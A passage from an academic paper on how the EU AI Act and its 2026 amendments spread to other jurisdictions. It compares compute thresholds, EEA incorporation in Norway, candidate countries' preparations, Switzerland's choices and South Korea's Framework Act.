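The Omnibus also added a ban on sexual material to the Act. The Commission counts the ban as one practice, but the law contains two provisions, one on non-consensual, realistic intimate images of identifiable people and one on child sexual abuse material. Developers of ordinary image generators can breach them too, if their system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

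Other changes loosened the Act. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. AI in machinery moved largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must update with corresponding requirements. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where it can limit high-risk duties because other product laws already give equivalent protection.

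The most relevant change for the Code of Practice is that the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law, and give the code "general validity" throughout the Union. According to the Omnibus's preamble, formal approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its conclusion.

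A code's influence therefore depends heavily on who signs it. A separate code on marking AI-generated content had more than 180 organisations on its first list of signatories, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But the EU has given up one way of making voluntary commitments firmer.

Dhiman calls the Act's demands "stable in kind but volatile in timing". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gained time. She wanted deeper reform because she believes the Act overregulates high-risk systems, so her complaint supports the view that its core remains intact. Both descriptions fit the main high-risk requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, but fit the prohibitions and the treatment of machinery less well.

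### Standards that are still drafts

Even where the Act's wording has not changed, much of its practical meaning depends on harmonised standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Their original deadline was April 2025, later moved to August 2026, according to a timeline published by the Council of the European Union.

The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, then shortened their procedure. They normally send a draft out for comment (the enquiry) and later put it to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an October 2025 decision that lets them skip the vote if the enquiry is positive. They deal with any comments in the next version, which they begin as soon as they publish the standard. A company could therefore adopt a new standard while CEN and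 CENELEC are already revising it.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was completed first. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and lists it as in force from 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management standard was still a draft out for enquiry in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published AI standards and 35 under development. That count overstates progress on the Act because the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

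The European Ombudsman cites a Court of Justice ruling that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private bodies write them. The Ombudsman also notes that following them can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. The members of CEN and CENELEC include the national standards bodies of Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, which are outside the Union. These countries have no vote on the Act, but their standards bodies can help settle what it requires in practice.

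Outsiders may find that work hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the problem with the Commission in November.

### What a legislature copies from a changing text

Suppose Colombia had copied the 2024 Act word for word in 2025. By December 2026, the EU's amendments would have left Colombia's law stricter than the EU's on AI literacy and without the EU's ban on sexual images made without consent. Courts in Lisbon apply the amended Act automatically, but Colombia's legislature would have to pass each amendment itself.

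Colombia would also have copied references to standards that mostly did not exist. It could wait for the European standards, write its own or use an international alternative, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation manages AI. Dhiman points out, however, that ISO/IEC 42001 governs a company's processes, not a particular product's entry to the market.

Legislators may copy wording that the EU has discarded. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Both quoted phrases were in the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. The EU later replaced the Parliament's definition with a new one for GPAI models.

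The wording is so close that coincidence is unlikely, though California's drafters may have found it in another bill or an academic paper. Even if they took the definition directly from the Parliament, it would not count as Europeanisation on a strict reading of Radaelli, because the EU defined it but never consolidated it. This result is awkward because few foreign AI laws contain such a clear trace of EU wording. Recording the borrowing as diffusion of a draft would be more sensible than treating it as evidence that California adopted the Act's approach.

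### One number in four laws

SB 53's definition of a frontier model has another borrowed element, a threshold for the computation used in training. Four governments have used such a threshold to identify the models that need special attention.

| Measure | Date | Threshold (operations) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023; rescinded January 2025 | More than 10^26 | Reports to the federal government, including safety test results |
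| EU AI Act | Political deal December 2023; in force August 2024 | More than 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities and, with it, the duties for systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10^26 | Classification as a frontier model, with duties on catastrophic risk |
| South Korea's enforcement decree | Draft November 2025; in force January 2026 | At least 10^26 | Classification as high-performance AI, with safety duties |

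The EU's threshold is ten times lower than those in California and South Korea. A data centre that performs 10^19 operations a second would reach the EU's threshold after about 12 days of training and the other two after about 116 days. A model trained there for 60 days would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall below the other two thresholds.

The Korean figure of 10^26 is the total computation used in training, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it. Some accounts confuse this total with a speed. An English translation of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the amount "cumulative" but then refers to operations "per second". The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also gives the figure per second. A machine of that speed would be ten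 million times as fast as the data centre in the example. The law and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

The American executive order preceded the EU's political deal by almost six weeks, and the Parliament's June 2023 position had no compute threshold. The order's threshold therefore cannot have come from the final Act. The EU's negotiators could have taken the idea from the order, but the dates do not prove that they did.

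Both may have drawn on the same earlier work. In July 2023, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a paper on regulating frontier AI that gave 10^26 operations as one possible threshold. Its lead author, Anderljung, later helped draft the EU's Code. When the same few experts advise several governments, those governments can adopt similar rules without copying each other.

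The thresholds also reflect different aims. In December 2023 the Commission said that 10^25 would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American threshold was high enough to apply mainly to the next generation of models. A government could borrow the idea of a compute threshold from the EU and still set it higher to regulate fewer models.

A shared number is weak evidence of borrowing, because legislators like powers of ten and only two or three were plausible in 2023. Shared wording is stronger evidence, and SB 53 repeats the federal order's phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An unsuccessful California bill of 2024 had also used the order's number. Schwab and colleagues add that SB 53's central concepts, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart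 in the EU's rules. California seems to have taken this threshold from the federal order, even though the accompanying definition of a foundation model resembles a European draft.

South Korea's ministry explained that it had considered trends abroad, "such as the U.S." standard of 10^26, along with progress in the technology. A footnote lists the EU's 10^25 beside California's 10^26, so Korean officials knew the European number when they chose the American one. However, the same document cites the AI Act as a precedent for excluding national security.

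Official explanations are limited evidence too, because a ministry that wants to reassure American companies has a reason to mention an American standard, whatever persuaded it in private. The explanation also covers only the number chosen for the threshold. South Korea's parliament passed the underlying law in December 2024, when both the American order and the AI Act were in force, and left the number to the decree. Either the order or the Act could have suggested using a threshold.

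The federal order had been out of force for ten months when the Korean ministry referred to the American standard, but its number was still in use because California had adopted it. This resembles the process Radaelli describes, in which a rule takes shape in one place and then enters another's law, except that this rule took shape in the United States rather than the EU.

### Is making the rule part of Europeanisation?

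Radaelli is ambiguous about whether making a rule is part of Europeanisation. His definition begins with processes of "construction", which seems to include it. But in the same 2000 paper he recommends keeping the formation of EU policy conceptually separate from its effects in national politics. He recognises that the two are connected in practice, since member states bring their own preferences to Brussels and are later subject to the resulting policy.

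One way to reconcile the passages is to say that the researcher must describe construction but not count it as an effect. The researcher would study the drafting of the Code to learn what the rule is and where it came from, and would count as Europeanisation only what changes in a country or company because of the rule. This fits Radaelli's request for a separation, though it gives "construction" a smaller role than its place in the definition suggests.

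Saurugger and Radaelli's later emphasis on feedback supports a broader reading, in which taking part in EU policy-making can itself change the participants. For example, a developer might learn new risk-assessment methods in a workshop on the Code and use them before anyone signs it. This is already Europeanisation on the broader reading, but a by-product of policy formation on the narrower one.

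The choice matters most for developers, because a rule they proposed can later apply to them. For example, a company might have tested its models for biological risks since 2023, recommended this practice to the Code's drafters and signed the Code in 2025. Treating both its recommendation and its later testing as Europeanisation would count one unchanged practice as evidence twice. Only what the company added because of the Code may count, such as sending its results to the AI Office or also testing for manipulation.

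### Does the origin matter?

A defender of the framework could reply that it matters little who first thought of a rule, because most laws contain borrowed ideas. The EU's contribution might be to choose one of these ideas, give it legal force and pass it on to others. Radaelli's monetary example suggests that he would accept this.

The reply has merit where the EU makes a voluntary rule binding. A developer can rewrite its own safety policy whenever competition makes it inconvenient, and the Seoul commitments had no regulator to enforce them. The Act turned evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting into legal duties. A country that copies those duties has taken their legal form from the EU, since Anthropic's policy was voluntary.

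But saying that the EU passed a rule on is also a causal claim, and it needs evidence. The evidence should be something the EU added or changed that also appears abroad. The definition of AI fails this test because other countries can get nearly the same words from the OECD. The compute threshold also fails, at least for California and South Korea, because the EU's distinctive contribution was the lower number and neither adopted it.

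The deadlines for reporting incidents are a better candidate for rules first made in the EU. The Code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, and 15 for serious harm to health, among other harms. The periods of 2, 10 and 15 days also appear in the Act's rules for high-risk systems and in the EU's 2017 law on medical devices, which predates the developers' frameworks. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report, but one matching number again proves little. A foreign law with all four deadlines for the same four kinds of harm would be much harder to explain without EU influence.

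## Neighbouring states that are bound or expected to adopt the Act

Norway takes part in the EU's single market under a treaty that commits it to adopting the laws governing that market. If Norwegian law ever contains the EU's deadlines for reporting AI incidents, that treaty will be the reason. Candidate countries such as Serbia and Ukraine have to adopt EU law before they can join. It is harder to explain why some of these neighbours adopt a rule early and others late or only in part, and political scientists have developed a theory about this specifically for countries outside the Union.

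### Why a government adopts rules it did not make

In *Governance by conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) reported on a project that compared how Central and Eastern European candidates adopted EU rules in many policy areas. They found that an "external incentives model" explained the results best. In this model, the EU offers a reward for adopting its rules, and a government accepts if it values the reward enough to outweigh the domestic disadvantages. How well this works depends on how large those disadvantages are and how credible the offer is.

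Credibility has two sides. The government must believe that it will get the reward if it complies, and also that it won't get it otherwise. In a simplified notation that is not theirs, a government adopts the rules if

(p − q) × R > C

where R is the value of the reward, p the chance of receiving it after complying, q the chance of receiving it without complying, and C the domestic cost.

Suppose a government values membership at 100 and the burden of the necessary reforms at 30. If it sees a 90% chance of joining with the reforms and a 10% chance without them, reforming adds 80 in expected value, so it goes ahead. If EU members start to quarrel about enlargement and the chance of joining with the reforms falls to 30%, reforming adds only 20, so the government waits. It also waits if it expects the EU to admit it regardless, because reforming then barely improves its chance of joining.

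Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restated the model in more detail. Governments respond better when rewards are large and come soon, and when conditions spell out what they must do. Adopting the rules can lose a government votes, provoke opposition from veto players and require money to run new institutions. In the eastern enlargement, the risk of losing power mattered mainly for conditions about democracy, while the clarity of the conditions mattered more for ordinary policy rules. The AI Act consists mostly of ordinary policy rules, so its missing standards and shifting dates should slow adoption even where politicians do not object to it.

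Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compared their model with two alternatives. In social learning, a government adopts a rule because the EU has persuaded it that the rule is right. In lesson-drawing, it adopts the rule to solve a problem of its own. It would be social learning if a Moldovan minister required labels on AI-generated audio because colleagues in Brussels had convinced her that listeners have a right to know. It would be lesson-drawing if she did so because fraudsters were cloning voices and the EU's labels seemed to help. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier later admitted that they had "somewhat carelessly" used lesson-drawing to cover both choosing a rule because it works and copying one because it seems the proper thing to have. They found that social learning and lesson-drawing mattered mostly where the EU had not offered membership.

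The model was less accurate about what happened after countries joined. It implied that they would comply less once they had received their reward, but between 2008 and 2015 most of the new members had better records on single-market law than most of the old ones. Poland was the main exception. The new members may have done well because the offices and procedures they had built as candidates kept working after they joined, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier cite some evidence that better-prepared countries performed better. Radaelli would call this institutionalisation, which can easily be overlooked in a theory about rewards.

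### How a regulation reaches Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

The European Economic Area (EEA) extends the single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) but not to the EU. Schimmelfennig calls the countries closest to the Union "quasi-member states". A regulation that applies directly in Lisbon still has no force in Oslo until it has gone through a separate procedure:

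1. While the Commission is drafting a law, it must informally consult experts from the EFTA states as it consults those from member states. Article 99 of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* requires this, but the EFTA states get no vote on the law.
2. After the EU adopts the law, EFTA's working groups assess it and its secretariat drafts a decision to incorporate it into the EEA Agreement. As EFTA explains, the draft may include "adaptations", which adjust the law to fit the agreement or a country's circumstances.
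3. The EEA Joint Committee, which brings together the EU and the three states, adopts the decision by consensus. According to EFTA (2025), the three states speak with one voice there, so Norway cannot go ahead while Iceland or Liechtenstein objects.
4. If the law requires changes that only a national parliament can make, the decision takes effect after that parliament has agreed.
5. Norway and Iceland then pass national legislation to give the regulation force. In Liechtenstein, an incorporated regulation applies without this step.

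*Incorporation and Implementation* (2019), an article in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*, distinguishes the incorporation of an EU law into the EEA Agreement from its later implementation in national law. A country can be late with either, but it cannot rewrite a regulation when implementing it, because the Agreement requires states to take over a regulation "as such". Norway's planned AI law will therefore give legal force to the EU's text, with any agreed adaptations, and add national provisions on matters such as supervision. This leaves Norway less freedom than a member state has with a directive.

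The EFTA Surveillance Authority checks that the three states keep their commitments, much as the Commission does for member states, and it can take a state to the EFTA Court. National authorities oversee companies. Norway has already chosen its communications regulator, Nkom, to coordinate market surveillance and act as the contact point for the EU, as Eckhoff sets out in *Norges KI-tilsyn*.

GPAI models do not fit this arrangement, because the Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise their providers. In its December 2024 assessment, published in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, the ministry concluded that this would need an adaptation. It concluded the same about EU-level supervision of systems built on a provider's own model, which it saw as a transfer of authority. The Digital Omnibus has since expanded that supervision, so the negotiators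 probably have more to settle than in 2024. In other fields, the EEA states have often given the EFTA Surveillance Authority comparable powers over companies on their territory.

The same assessment treated police and criminal justice as outside the scope of the EEA Agreement. Norway may therefore have to decide separately whether to adopt the Act's limits on live facial recognition by police.

### How far the Act has got in the EEA

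The Norwegian government has wanted to adopt the Act quickly, to avoid having different rules from its main market. Its *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* announced a law that would take effect from late summer 2026. The ministry consulted on a draft in 2025 and received almost 150 responses. In one of them, *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the welfare agency Nav broadly supported the draft and wanted flexible powers whose details the government could fill in as it gained experience.

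The Norwegian government missed its date and now hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, depending partly on talks with the EU, as *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026) reported in August. *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government opened a consultation on the Omnibus amendments on 30 October. Two weeks later, a ministry note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) confirmed that the Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement and that the Norwegian law still had no set date. Because incorporation is a joint decision, the Act does not yet apply as EEA law in Iceland or Liechtenstein either.

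Some of the delay reflects an ordinary backlog. The EEA Council's *Progress report of the EEA Joint Committee* (2025) counted 615 EU acts awaiting incorporation on 1 October 2025. The committee had incorporated 445 between January and late October, or about 45 a month, so clearing the backlog would take over 13 months. The AI Act has now waited more than twice that long since its publication in July 2024. It is harder to incorporate than most of the waiting acts, many of which are routine and technical.

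The ministry believes that Norway has few or no GPAI providers, so the question of who supervises them matters less for Norwegian companies than for the principle of letting an EU institution fine a company outside the EU. A simple comparison of Norwegian and EU rules would miss this difficulty, because Norway could agree with every duty in the Act and still object to who enforces it.

The Act already binds Norwegian companies whose AI systems people use in the EU, but a chatbot that serves only Norwegians does not yet need the label the Act requires. In the meantime, existing Norwegian laws on privacy, crime and copyright apply to AI. If companies label their chatbots in Norway before any law requires it, researchers could better explain this by the EU market or customers' expectations than by the EEA Agreement.

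### How candidates could prepare for a law they cannot yet apply

Candidate countries have to adopt the *acquis*, the whole body of EU law, before they join. They can do much of this early for directives by passing national statutes. A regulation takes direct effect only on the day of accession, so they have to prepare for it before it applies to them.

*Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026) addresses this problem for the Western Balkans, Ukraine and Moldova. The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights organisation, published it in June. Krivokapić and Muftić found no official EU guidance on the problem, because the EU designed its negotiations when directives made up more of the acquis. Their paper, which includes contributions from experts in Serbia and Ukraine, proposes legal and institutional designs but does not test how well any method has worked.

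It describes three ways to bring EU rules into national law early. A country can copy the text word for word, write its own provisions with the same substance, or refer to the EU law in a national statute. According to the paper, references are rare and hard to use because the acquis is complex and national constitutions may limit their use.

Krivokapić and Muftić base their advice on each EU law on who enforces it, how much a country needs it now and how soon the country might join. National authorities enforce most of the GDPR, so candidates should adopt its substance early. The Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act almost alone, so copying it early brings little benefit. The AI Act falls between them, since national authorities and the Commission share its enforcement.

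| Countries | Prospect of joining | Advice for laws with shared enforcement, such as the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro, Albania | Fairly near | Pass stand-by acts that take effect on accession, and prepare the national authorities |
| Ukraine, Moldova | Politically fast, but with severe constraints | Adopt selected urgent parts now while building institutions |
| Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo | Five to ten years or more, and uncertain | Identify gaps and set up institutions, then pass temporary laws on the parts most useful at home |

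Albania should train people to inspect the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, but not create its own version of the AI Office, which would have no purpose once Albania joins the EU. Serbia might reasonably regulate hiring software sooner, because a stand-by act could otherwise go unused for a decade.

The advice fits poorly with the external incentives model because it asks the most distant candidates to put the most substance into law before joining, and those governments have the weakest incentive to do it. Krivokapić and Muftić partly recognise this when they warn that some incumbents benefit from having no rules. They propose separate agreements that would bring Western Balkan countries into parts of the EU's digital system before membership, with benefits that the EU could suspend. Their precedent is the Commission's 2026 recommendation to negotiate agreements on mobile roaming.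 The EU would then be offering smaller rewards sooner, which under the model should work better than one large reward in the distant future.

Candidate countries may find it harder to build institutions than to pass laws. Krivokapić and Muftić report that when a country begins its preparations, the regulators that would apply EU digital law are often incomplete and sometimes do not exist. Candidates need authorities with clear mandates, money and some experience of enforcement, as well as procedures for handling complaints and working with the EU. For AI, they also need market surveillance authorities and bodies that can assess products. Krivokapić and Muftić fear that complex new duties could overload weak institutions and set back reforms already under way.

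### AI bills in four candidate countries

Serbia, Ukraine, Moldova and Türkiye had all begun work on AI policy by mid-2025, but none had enacted a general AI law.

Serbia's government formed a working group in 2024 to draft an AI law, and Moldova's published a white paper on AI and data governance the same year. Ukraine's digital ministry chose in 2023 to offer companies voluntary tools first, such as a code of conduct, and leave a law like the EU's until later. This plan looks partly like lesson-drawing, since the ministry intended to give companies time to learn before binding them. But the ministry also expected to adopt the EU's rules eventually because Ukraine wants to join, so the prospect of membership still determines which rules it aims to adopt.

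In June 2024 the Turkish parliament received a short AI bill with clear traces of the EU's text. For prohibited AI, it proposed fines of up to 35 million lira (about €1 million) or 7% of turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% in the Act. For false information, it proposed 1.5% of turnover, the figure in the EU's political deal of December 2023, although the final Act has 1%. The drafters seem to have borrowed from a version that the EU later changed, as with California's definition of a foundation model. In practice Türkiye has relied on a national strategy, presidential decrees and guidelines for particular sectors.

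A country can use figures set by the EU without expecting a reward. By 2017, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier considered Türkiye's membership prospect among the least credible of any candidate, and about half of its negotiating chapters were frozen. *Stretching a concept to its limits?* argues that the EU's influence there has been moderate and selective, and depends mostly on whether EU conditions help domestic politicians gain or keep power. On that view, a Turkish government is more likely to adopt the parts of the Act that suit its agenda than the whole Act.

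In 2017, the Western Balkans also had reason to doubt the EU's promise of membership, but not its threat to withhold benefits. The EU accounted for nearly 75% of the region's trade, against 5.5% for China and 4.7% for Russia, so no other power could easily replace what the EU was withholding. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived enlargement, and the EU opened accession negotiations with Ukraine and Moldova in 2024. Under the model, we would expect both countries to align their laws with the EU's faster, although the war also makes that work harder for Ukraine.

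### Switzerland's decision not to copy the Act

Switzerland is surrounded by the single market and sends about half of its goods exports to the EU. But its voters narrowly rejected joining the EEA in 1992, and it deals with the EU through separate agreements on particular subjects. None of these agreements obliges it to adopt the AI Act.

In February 2025 Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention without aligning Swiss law with the Act. It had also considered doing both, or continuing with rules for individual sectors instead. The changes to Swiss law will mainly affect public authorities, and sector rules and voluntary measures will cover much of the rest. The Federal Council asked the justice ministry to prepare a draft for consultation by the end of 2026, and Switzerland still has no general AI statute.

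The Swiss government can leave exporters to comply with the Act and spare companies that sell only in Switzerland. This approach works less well for products that need a conformity assessment. The EU and Switzerland have an agreement to recognise each other's assessments, but the EU stopped updating it for medical devices in 2021, after Switzerland abandoned talks on a wider treaty. Swiss manufacturers have since needed a representative in the EU to sell those devices there. If the same happened with AI in other regulated products once the high-risk rules apply to them in 2028, Swiss exporters would have more reason to ask their government to align Swiss law with the Act.

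### Conditionality or fit?

The table places each country among Radaelli's four outcomes. Norway needs two of them.

| Country | Outcome so far | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Inertia in law; absorption in administration | No AI statute yet, but the government has a draft and has chosen a supervisor |
| Iceland, Liechtenstein | Inertia | The Joint Committee has not incorporated the Act |
| Serbia, Moldova | Inertia as of mid-2025 | Preparatory work without a statute |
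| Ukraine | Limited absorption as of mid-2025 | Voluntary tools first, with an EU-style law planned |
| Türkiye | Inertia as of mid-2025 | A bill that borrowed from the Act but had not become law |
| Switzerland | Inertia | A deliberate decision to keep its own approach |

Switzerland's decision not to copy the Act falls under inertia in Radaelli's scheme, which has no separate outcome for a considered refusal. The label is slightly misleading, because the government studied the Act before deciding. Nothing here amounts to transformation, and the decision isn't retrenchment because Switzerland never had an AI law on the EU's model to abandon.

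Comparing Norway with Switzerland gives the best evidence on whether conditionality or fit matters more. Both are rich countries with capable regulators, data protection laws similar to the EU's and a great deal of European trade. If fit were decisive, they should have responded to the Act in much the same way. Norway intends to adopt the whole text, except for what falls outside the EEA, while Switzerland has chosen not to. Most candidate countries fit the Act less well than Switzerland does and still expect to adopt it. Conditionality explains these intentions better than fit does, if it includes the threat of losing existing market access.

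Two countries are too few to settle the question, especially since Swiss voters rejected EEA membership long before anyone proposed an AI law. The same reluctance to accept EU rules could explain both decisions.

Conditionality explains the timing of adoption less well. The EEA Agreement allows part of an annex to be suspended if the parties cannot agree on a new law, but they have avoided doing this. Norway can therefore be late without much fear of losing market access, and the postponement of the high-risk rules has further reduced the consequences of its delay. Fit doesn't explain the delay well either, because the Norwegian government wants the rules. The unsettled division of powers between the EU and EFTA institutions and the queue of EU laws awaiting incorporation into the Agreement are more likely causes.

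Low credibility and weak institutions both predict slow adoption, so the candidates' record so far fits either explanation. One test would be whether Montenegro and Albania, which are closer to the reward of membership, start building AI authorities before Serbia does.

The Act bound some EU member states before they had named the authorities that would apply it. None of these neighbours is in that position yet. Norway has a supervisor but no AI statute for it to enforce. The candidate countries face a greater risk, because a parliament can pass a stand-by act quickly, but recruiting people who can inspect a hiring program takes years. If a country's authority still has no staff on the day of accession, the Act will become binding there with nobody ready to enforce it.

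## Legislatures with no duty to follow the EU

South Korea and Brazil are not candidates for EU membership, and no treaty requires them to adopt the AI Act. Their legislators can copy it, borrow a phrase from it or ignore it. If they copy it, neither a treaty obligation nor the promise of membership can be the reason, so these countries test Radaelli's other mechanisms better than Norway or Serbia do.

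The August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on what such legislatures have done. It covers twenty jurisdictions that have no developer of frontier models but matter as markets or rule-makers. Seventeen are countries outside the Union, including Australia and Kenya, and the other three are France, Germany and the EU itself.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

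In June and July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's official texts, including statutes, decrees, regulators' guidance, strategies and bills. They included a text if it defined GPAI or a narrower class such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models, such as loss of control. They then looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, the legal form of the text and how firmly it was worded. They also recorded 205 absences of such provisions, to distinguish a country without incident reporting, for example, from one that nobody had checked. An AI model proposed most of the codes, and a researcher checked each one against the text.

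The sample contains 101 instruments, of which 42 define GPAI or something close to it. Together they contain 382 provisions on the four subjects, and 85 of these (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU accounts for 26 of the 85 and Brazil for 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, so most of what their governments have produced is guidance, strategy or unfinished legislation.

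Of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition, fifteen apply their rules to a model if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use training compute as a capability trigger and let an authority designate a model.

Other jurisdictions have copied the Act's rules for systems more than its rules for models. Schwab and colleagues find that jurisdictions other than South Korea have adopted the high-risk classification, and that none has adopted the GPAI category by name. Legislators abroad have therefore borrowed most from the part of the Act that the EU has postponed until December 2027. No instrument in the sample from outside the EU and its member states ties the deadline for reporting an incident to a defined level of harm, as the EU's graduated deadlines do. Such deadlines would have been good evidence of borrowing.

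Schwab and colleagues also conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. In one passage, however, they treat South Korea as an exception, counting Article 30 of its AI law as such a duty. The article's English heading, published under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), is "Support for verification and certification". That sounds like help for companies that want a certificate rather than a duty to get one, so the general conclusion is probably right. Article 32 does oblige operators of the largest models to identify, assess and mitigate risks, but a company could assess its risks on paper without running the adversarial tests that the EU requires.

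### A coding scheme built partly from the Act

Schwab and colleagues drew their four subjects and their definition of GPAI from the AI Act, the OECD's work and the G7's Hiroshima Process. They warn that the EU's high coverage partly reflects this choice of sources.

The same choice could exaggerate the EU's influence on everyone else. Suppose a country required developers of powerful AI models to buy insurance. Insurance isn't one of the four subjects, so the survey would record four absences and the country would seem to have done nothing. If its neighbour published vague guidance on reporting incidents, the survey would record a provision and the neighbour would seem to be moving towards the EU. Such a survey finds foreign rules mainly where they overlap with the Act's, so some of the convergence it finds results from the choice of subjects.

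The survey is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out AI rules unrelated to general-purpose models, including many of the rules that other countries are most likely to have borrowed. For Peru, it lists only prohibitions, although Bologa thought Peru had followed the Act more closely than almost any other country. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) also lists Peru among the countries with a general AI law, and the implementing rules for Peru's law took effect in January 2026.

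The figures on legal force are less vulnerable to either problem, because whether a provision is in a statute doesn't depend on where the researchers' categories came from. But the researchers made one record for each section of a text, so a law that spreads its duties over ten short sections scores higher than one that puts them all in a single long section. The survey also doesn't show where drafters found their ideas. Learning that requires a closer look at individual countries.

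### South Korea's Framework Act and the AI Act compared

South Korea's Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Park calls it the world's first fully implemented general AI law, because the EU's high-risk rules had not yet started to apply. The table compares the two laws as of December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's Framework Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nine, by the Commission's count | None |
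| Class defined by use | High-risk systems | High-impact AI |
| Class defined by the model | GPAI models, with extra duties for systemic risk | High-performance AI |
| Main duties for the class defined by use | Risk management, documentation, quality management, conformity assessment | Risk management, explanation of results, user protection, human oversight, records |
| Foreign reach | Anyone placing a system or model on the EU market; systems whose output is used in the Union | Acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea |
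| Local representative | Required of GPAI providers established outside the Union | Required only above certain thresholds |
| Highest fine | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million | 30 million won |

The Korean and EU laws are most alike in the classes of AI they define by use. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Korean law by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten areas in which AI can be high-impact. They include energy, medical devices, hiring, loans, student assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, and the EU's high-risk rules also cover all of these in some form. The Korean list has no separate entries for migration or the courts, but it has one for nuclear facilities, and the government can add other areas by decree.

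The classes based on the model differ more. In the EU, a model that reaches the compute threshold is presumed to belong to the class, but the provider can contest this. In South Korea, a model must reach a higher threshold and meet two further conditions, which the International Trade Administration describes as the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A model could therefore exceed both thresholds and still fall outside the Korean class.

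Korean duties on high-impact AI are lighter than the EU's. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, written before the final decree, companies must check in advance whether their product is high-impact and may ask the ministry to confirm it, but they only have to "endeavor" to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Public bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed this way. The EU law has no equivalent preference, so South Korea seems to have added this incentive itself.

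The Korean law may reach further abroad than the EU's. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it could cover a foreign company that affects the Korean market only indirectly, for example through AI-driven analytics. But a foreign company needs a local representative only if it has at least 1 trillion won in worldwide revenue, 10 billion won in Korean AI revenue or a million daily users in Korea, or if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. OpenAI and Google meet the size thresholds, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*.

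The largest difference is in the fines. Under the Korean law, a company with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won risks a fine of at most 0.003% of that revenue. The EU's lowest percentage cap, 1%, would come to 10 billion won, more than 300 times as much. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), South Korea fines a company for breaching the high-impact duties only if the company then ignores a corrective order.

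These orders may matter more than the fines. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reads the law as allowing the ministry to stop a company from providing high-impact AI until it has put the required safeguards in place. A company that ignored the order would again face a fine of at most 30 million won. But few large companies would want to openly defy a ministry, and the order could hurt their reputation.

For now the ministry is hardly using these powers. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry is putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents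 on the draft decree that describe an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The duties are law, but it is too early to say whether South Korea has a working regulator to enforce them.

### Why South Korea chose an EU-style law

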